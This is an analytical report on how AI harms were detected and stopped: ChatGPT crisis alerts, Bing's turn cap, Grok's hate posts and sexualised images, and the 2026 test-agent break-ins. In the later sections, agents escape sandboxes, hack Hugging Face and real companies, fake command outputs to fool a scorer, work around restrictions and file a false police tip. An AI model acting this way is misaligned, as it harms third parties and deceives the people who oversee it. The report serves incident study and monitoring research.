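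When Raine died, ChatGPT had no way to alert anyone. OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn. It may now notify a parent who has linked their account to their teenager's if both the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, who can nominate one person in advance. When the software flags a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up, without details of the chat.

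This is a careful compromise, but it covers only people who set it up beforehand, and isolated users are probably the least likely to name anyone. Mistakes can also do harm, because a notification can reveal a teenager's private crisis to a parent they have good reason to fear. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect what the person is really experiencing. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert cited in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, warned that having people moderate such conversations would raise privacy concerns. If users expect staff to read what they write and pass it on, some will stop writing it, leaving the software and the reviewers with nothing to assess.

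OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm when deciding whether to tell the police. In August 2025, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. For threats to others, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context and ban the user if necessary, and a smaller number of cases are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk.

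A false alarm at this stage is worse than a wrongly blocked biology question, because a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing crime fiction, asking about a massacre in the news or venting about their boss. The looser rules OpenAI adopted will presumably catch more real threats but also produce more of these mistakes. OpenAI's description of the process includes no figures for flags, bans or referrals, so outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is sensible.

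### What might have changed the outcome

Here are both cases under the four questions.

| Field | Adam Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Customer use, September 2024 to April 2025 | Customer use; flagged June 2025, attack February 2026 |
| First signal | Moderation flags (alleged, possibly a replay); ChatGPT also suggested help over 100 times (OpenAI's statement) | Automated flag, which staff reviewed (admitted) |
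| Stopping layer | None | Staff, for the first account only; none for the attack |
| Explanation | Safety training may weaken in long chats (estimated) | Case fell below the referral threshold; second account missed (admitted) |
| Had harm occurred? | One death, after the alleged flags; ChatGPT's role disputed | Eight people killed and 27 injured, eight months after the flag; ChatGPT's role disputed |
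| Narrow and wide counts | First signal: filter in the narrow count, unknown in the wide; nothing to count as a stop | First signal: filter in the narrow count, unknown in the wide; the ban counts as human judgement in both |

In the table, the Tumbler Ridge incident ends with the attack. The entry would be different if the incident were defined as the misuse of one account, because OpenAI caught that in June 2025. A threat report written that autumn could have listed the ban as a success.

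A better classifier would not have helped with Van Rootselaar's first account, because the existing one worked. Better detection of returning users might well have helped with the second account. In Raine's case, a classifier that used the whole history should have rated the final photograph very differently. But if the figures in the complaint are right, 23 messages had already scored above 90%, which was more than enough to justify a human review.

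Understanding the model might have helped more in the Raine case than at Tumbler Ridge, because the alleged harm came partly from ChatGPT's own replies. If researchers knew why safety training weakens in long conversations, they might be able to prevent it, though an ordinary test with longer conversations was enough to reveal the weakness. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's staff had to judge whether a teenager meant what she wrote, and they could have learned little about that from the model's activations.

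A better response procedure is the most plausible remedy in both cases. Raine was a minor living with his parents, and an alert could have reached them months before he died. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has said it would now refer the account, which is strong evidence that its threshold was the problem. It is much less certain that either step would have saved lives. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That depends on what the police would have found in June 2025, and on whether their actions then would still have mattered eight months later.

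## Harmful behaviour that the public noticed first

OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account long before the public knew of it. The failures below all happened in customer use, and the first known signal of each came from users, journalists or outside researchers. The flattering GPT-4o update is a borderline case because OpenAI's testers had noticed something odd before its users did.

### Bing and the conversation cap

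Microsoft launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on February 7, 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot soon went off topic and made rude or bizarre remarks. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), researchers and journalists got it to become "emotional" and to reveal internal information. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

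Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". A chatbot normally processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so one strange exchange can affect every later reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. After 50 turns in a day, the chatbot stopped working for that user until the next day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*.

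Microsoft loosened the caps almost at once:

- A few days later it allowed 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.
- On February 24 it raised the daily cap to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports.
- About two weeks after the original cap, users were getting 8 turns per conversation, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*.
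- Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* describes a further increase in both caps.

This is the clearest case of a usage limit stopping bad behaviour. The evidence is indirect, since Microsoft's announcement doesn't count bad replies before and after the limit. But if a fault appears mainly in long conversations, ending every conversation after five turns should remove most of it. Although staff imposed the limit, this report counts the limit itself as the layer that stopped the behaviour, because Microsoft kept its model running and the limit ended each conversation automatically.

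Most Bing users, unlike the hackers in Anthropic's threat reports, had no motive to get round a usage limit. But the cap ended good conversations along with bad ones. Microsoft defended it by saying that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures don't show how many conversations fell in between, and users complained enough that Microsoft promised to bring back longer chats.

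"Confused" describes the chatbot's behaviour but doesn't explain it. Microsoft's post contains nothing about the model's internals, and the company didn't need to understand them to choose this remedy.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has an account on the social network X, where it answers users in public. In July 2025 that account posted a series of antisemitic comments, some of which praised Hitler.

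xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before. Over the July 4 weekend, as Czopek describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the company updated the public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a code update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that these told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". They also led Grok to draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones.

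The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then paused Grok's public replies, though people could still talk to it privately. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. xAI's staff therefore stopped the harmful behaviour. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), Grok's account said that xAI acted after "being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping the company identify problems quickly.

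The cause is less settled than xAI's apology suggests. On July 9 Musk said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which would make the users who provoked it partly responsible. xAI then investigated and blamed the old instructions. On July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

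These explanations could all be partly true. An instruction to be blunt might be harmless in one model and disastrous in another that has learned from a lot of extremist text. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts followed the update and xAI removed the instructions afterwards. However, xAI also paused the account and added a check for hate speech at about the same time, so it's unclear which change stopped the posts. xAI's explanation should stay "estimated" because it comes from a review of code and instructions, with no reported examination of Grok's activations.

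### Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI had added an image generator to Grok in the summer of 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.

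In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

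The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million out of 4.6 million. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither study could establish how many of the people shown had consented.

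CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000 over eleven days. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that there were "at least" that many, but 23,000 is the middle of a range. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling even at the low end.

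The first public signal was many complaints from users. Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok's account replied that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The reply is weak evidence of what xAI had found, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence even if nobody at the company has investigated.

X and xAI then took these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Where it applied | What happened |
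|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Warning that users who prompted illegal content would face penalties | X | Grok continued to post sexualised images on a huge scale |
| January 8–9 | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images | Grok on X, not the separate app | Far fewer images, but subscribers could continue |
| January 14 | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too | Grok's X account | Bikini edits mostly stopped; leotards and one-piece swimsuits still worked |
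| January 14 | Regional block on images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | All Grok and X users, but only where such images are illegal | Results unclear; X did not list the countries |

A paywall can quickly reduce the volume of abuse while a company builds something better, because it makes casual abuse less convenient and links the rest to payment details. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall after January 8. But a paywall doesn't filter requests by content, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the standalone app still made images without a subscription, so users could get around the restriction by switching apps. X kept the paywall after January 14 as an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). A paywall makes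 more sense in that role than as the main safeguard.

The block on edits worked much better in public than in private. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another. On January 14–16, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27–28 it complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), but samples this small could easily differ that much by chance.

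A London-based reporter was among those who got bikini images of a colleague. People in Britain can face prosecution for creating sexualised images of someone without consent, so either the regional block did not cover such images there or it failed. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis in which most of the user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding is harder to interpret, because xAI allowed adult content and some of the images may not have shown real people.

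None of these measures removed what Grok had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15.

The company's own block largely ended the harmful behaviour in public posts on X after about two weeks, but nothing had stopped it in private use by January 28. Nobody offered an explanation based on the model's internals, and it isn't clear what one would have added, since the image generator was doing what users asked.

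### The regulators' response and the EU ban

Officials in several countries acted before X introduced its block. Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to Grok, then restored it after X announced the new restrictions. A national block is crude, but it also covers the private app, which X's filter did not. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission followed with its own investigation on January 26. In the US, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating explicit images without consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent them.

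The official pressure probably helped bring about the January restrictions, though X was also facing public outrage. Formal penalties have been much slower to come. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and on December 3 Vergnolle described the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

The EU also wrote a new rule. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" systems, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A parallel clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

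1. The system is intended to produce such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting use and acting on complaints. The provider can choose which measures to use, as long as they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. An outsider's complaint now has some legal force, because a provider that ignores reports of misuse may lose its defence.

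The ban may not cover many of the images that made Grok notorious. It applies to images of intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the regulation's introductory text excludes partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. So the ban doesn't seem to cover an ordinary bikini edit of an adult, even if it is humiliating. Regulators would have to use other laws against those images, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with the risks they create.

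Fines under the EU ban on AI nudification apps can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. It is too early to judge the ban, but on its second day NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

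### Why no filter caught these failures

A failure was one of detection if the company could have prevented the harm with a perfect detector for everything its own rules prohibited, and one of policy if that detector would not have flagged the behaviour because the company allowed it.

Bing's failure was mostly one of detection. Microsoft clearly didn't want a search engine that insulted its users. But filters usually check for recognisable kinds of dangerous content, and a reply can be hostile or clingy without containing any. Even if Microsoft had a working content filter, it was probably designed to catch other harms.

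**Grok's antisemitic posts** involved both kinds of failure. Praise for Hitler is relatively easy for a classifier to recognise, and all the posts came from one account that xAI controlled. xAI did not announce a pre-posting block on hate speech until after the scandal began, so the check was probably missing or too weak. The company had also told Grok to be less cautious about giving offence, so a filter would have had to catch the results of xAI's own instruction.

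**Grok's images of adults** look like a policy failure, and a better classifier is of little use to a company that has decided not to block the content. One of the Reuters prompts asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini and stated that nobody had asked her permission, so the lack of consent was easy to detect. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the same or nearly the same prompts. xAI could evidently restrict these edits too, because it did so on X within two weeks while still allowing them in its app and on its website.

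The images of children are different, because X professed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Either X had no adequate filter for these images or its filter failed. Public evidence doesn't settle which, so the entry should be "unknown". The Times sorted 525,000 images with only two models, so screening was probably technically feasible, though judging a person's age is harder than recognising a bikini.

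A comparable failure from autumn 2026 happened despite filters aimed at the right harm. OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person naked or in a sexual act. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that people can get round these blocks, and links to an October report in Ars Technica about researchers who easily tricked the companies' new models into making nudes. This is a red-team result, because outsiders found the weakness by testing for it. It is also the only failure in this group for which a more robust filter is the obvious remedy.

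## How the 2026 agent break-ins were noticed

Grok's failures happened in public, but hardly anyone was watching when AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, because most of the agents were running in tests that their developers believed were cut off from the internet. These were mainly cybersecurity tests, in which a developer tells an agent to break into a practice target to measure its hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off their production cyber filters for these tests, so the break-ins don't count as misses for those filters. Each catch below counts as a catch in real use, and its setting is "testing" unless stated otherwise.

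### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran on its research network. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used this service first to communicate with one another and then to reach the internet.

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26 some agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. This is the earliest known signal, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report what the team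 did about it.

On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

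OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the activity looked normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and exploit flaws. The same scan from a payroll program would probably have caused far more alarm. Whatever the reason, the software raised a correct alert and people examined it, but the decision that followed was wrong, as at Tumbler Ridge.

The agents carried on for another week, until their heavy use crashed Artifactory late on July 4. The outage set off an alert on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with fixes. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on July 8.

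According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that time, or did not understand what it meant. But their responders had described it on June 27, so the information apparently did not reach anyone beyond the people on call.

Stopping the run in June probably would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did stop the agents on July 5 and they found another way out about a day after the tests resumed. A better response would have been to keep the tests off until someone had worked out why the agents kept looking for ways out. Part of the reason was the test itself. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The company's review of the models' written reasoning also showed that agents had earned rewards in training for probing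 their surroundings, and that they did this more as training went on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents inferred that it might hold material related to their tests, and on July 10 one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers expose secrets. Later that day they ran their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator access across several systems.

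The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal network and messaging platform.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits an anomaly-detection system in which a language model sorts security alerts, and says that connecting several signals exposed the break-in. The company's later technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time, according to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

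The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Their last recorded action came almost two and a half days later, at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut off their network access. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The company's staff ended the intrusion, with some accidental help. A large share of the agents' runs had stopped around the start of July 12, for reasons outside investigators could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

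At this point Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Safety filters had hindered the investigation, though none were in place where the attack began. A refusal rate measured on ordinary traffic would barely reflect this disruption.

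OpenAI still did not know about its own role in the break-in. On July 17, after reading about it, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main takeaways.

An alert about a different attack finally led OpenAI to the answer. On July 19, agents in later test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at 12:03 UTC a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

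On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the discovery might not have come until Hugging Face traced that address.

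### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers.

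OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

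This false belief also led the agents to tamper with their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command outputs. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary for Redwood, that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But nearly every catch in these incidents depended on logs, so an agent that learns to fake its logs to fool a scorer could fool a human investigator as a side effect.

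At least one agent declined to take part, but its refusal did not stop the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it recognised that another agent was uploading malicious datasets.

The investigation had tight limits:

- **Time.** Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits.
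- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The message boards in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI itself were out of scope, and so were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.
- **Access.** The investigators could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.
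- **Method.** The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The work is therefore good evidence of how many agents there were and what they were trying to do, but it provides almost no evidence about why OpenAI took so long to notice. OpenAI is the only source on the alert dismissed in June. Its account is more credible for being detailed and embarrassing to the company, but no outsider has checked whether the on-call staff had good reason to let the run continue. One reader on LessWrong argued that people investigating serious AI incidents need the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators get, by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

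### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had not noticed its own models' break-ins when OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21. The news prompted Anthropic to search its records. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and contacted the affected organisations on July 27.

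In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so Claude didn't have to break out to reach the internet, unlike OpenAI's agents.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

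Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package within an hour. This was the fastest response in any of these incidents, and it came from an outside organization that knew nothing about the test. The removal limited the package's spread but did not stop the agent. Claude had already collected the credentials and was preparing another package when a time limit ended its session. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its review in July.

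An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It then noticed that the system had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped, without intervention from a filter or a person. This is limited evidence for trained refusal, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic thinks the stop may have been lucky.

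The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. Anthropic wrote that it could have caught the problem earlier by checking the internet connections before the tests or monitoring the logs in real time. Even someone reading the logs every few hours could have interrupted any of the runs, because each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

#### The incident that the first search missed

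In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the break-in in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The first review, in July, had missed it because the AI agents used to find test runs where internet access was possible overlooked a set of transcripts, so nobody searched them.

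Anthropic then ran a much larger search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. If the scan catches a share $r$ of such incidents, and each one is equally easy to find, the chance of catching all four is $r^4$. A scan that misses a third of them would still find all four about 20% of the time, since

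$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.20$$

The real uncertainty may be greater, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Dozens of comparable break-ins are unlikely to remain hidden in those transcripts, but one or two could.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept describing its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. In September it judged that the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. That conclusion drew on further experiments and, to a lesser extent, on the models' activations. All of this work came after the incidents were discovered.

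#### The METR review

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. The initial agreement, which Anthropic announced on September 9, was for eight weeks with an option to extend. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

Two announcements from October are easy to mistake for that report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement for METR researchers to use Anthropic's internal systems in safety reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out four days later. It relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, without the new access, and did not investigate the break-ins. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

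METR also tests AI agents. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its records had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

### Other incidents in tests and internal use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident, which occurred while it was testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left it out of the September assessment and plans to analyse it separately. Wijk and colleagues link to AISI's report when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so this behaviour may not be specific to OpenAI's training.

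Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins during tests, which are covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). One company's carelessness is a poor explanation, since four developers' models were involved. The incidents came to light within a few months of one another, although Anthropic's earliest dates from January. OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and it may have prompted other developers to do the same.

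Some of the later cases involved no hacking test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

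In the best-known example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A model can cause this kind of trouble just by filling in a form, without any hacking skill. These cases don't contradict Anthropic's September finding, which covered only incidents as severe as the four break-ins, but they show how much can fall below that threshold.

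OpenAI had another containment failure in September. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In June, OpenAI's staff had let one test run continue after finding that its agents were using Artifactory as a route through the network. Three months later, the company stopped far more work, losing 11 days of frontier training, over what seems to have been a smaller breach. This suggests that the Hugging Face attack had led it to take such signals more seriously.

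### First signals, delays and harm

The table lists the attack on Hugging Face separately from the earlier and later attacks on OpenAI's own systems because different signals exposed them and different people stopped them. A dash marks an uncoded field and does not mean that nobody noticed or that no harm occurred.

| Incident in 2026 | First signal | Delay | Stopping layer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
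| OpenAI: message board and Artifactory takeover, May–July | OpenAI team's observation in late May; security alert on June 27 | About six weeks from the observation to the July 5 shutdown; eight days from the alert | OpenAI staff, but only until tests resumed | Internal service compromised and knocked offline |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | More than two days before Hugging Face cut access; nine days before OpenAI made the connection | Hugging Face staff, after many runs had already ended | Code run on 41 server processes; credentials and four private code repositories taken |
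| OpenAI: attack on its own infrastructure, July 19 | Security alert | About five and a half hours from alert to first shutdowns | OpenAI staff | 956 internal secrets read |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Transcript search for METR | About seven months | Unknown | Outside systems entered |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Transcript review after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about four months | Unknown | User data downloaded and records deleted at one company |
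| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI's automatic checks; for Anthropic, the transcript review | Within an hour for PyPI; until July for Anthropic | PyPI for the package; session time limit for the agent | Malicious code run on 15 systems; one company's database entered |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Transcript review | Until July | The model itself | One company's application entered |
| AISI: test of Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | – | – |
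| Meta: test | – | – | – | One company's systems entered |
| Google: test | – | – | – | Three companies' systems entered |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July | – | About two months to detect and report | – | One false tip, marked as spam |
| OpenAI: research model online, September | – | – | OpenAI's pause covered training and evaluation | Limited internet access; further harm unknown |

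## Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have both run their monitors on records of past incidents to check whether the monitors would have raised the alarm sooner. In these replay tests, the record for an agent is a transcript of its written reasoning, its commands and their results, and the tester counts the steps that the monitor flags.

An offline monitor is simple to replay because it could only have raised an alert. A blocking monitor is harder, because its first block would have changed everything that followed. Anthropic therefore also restarted its models from a blocked step to see what they did next, though only a limited number of times.

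### Anthropic's three main incidents

In its September assessment, Anthropic replayed the break-ins by Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. It tested its new blocking monitor and three others.

**Cyber classifiers** are filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Anthropic tried the versions for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. The instructions probably triggered them, because they described an offensive hacking exercise.

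Anthropic then scored the agents' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. But many of the flagged turns came before the agent reached the internet, while it was still working inside the exercise. Anthropic calls these results "probe classifier scores", which suggests that the filter includes an activation probe. If so, blocks by Fable's cyber classifiers move from "unknown" to model understanding in the wide count.

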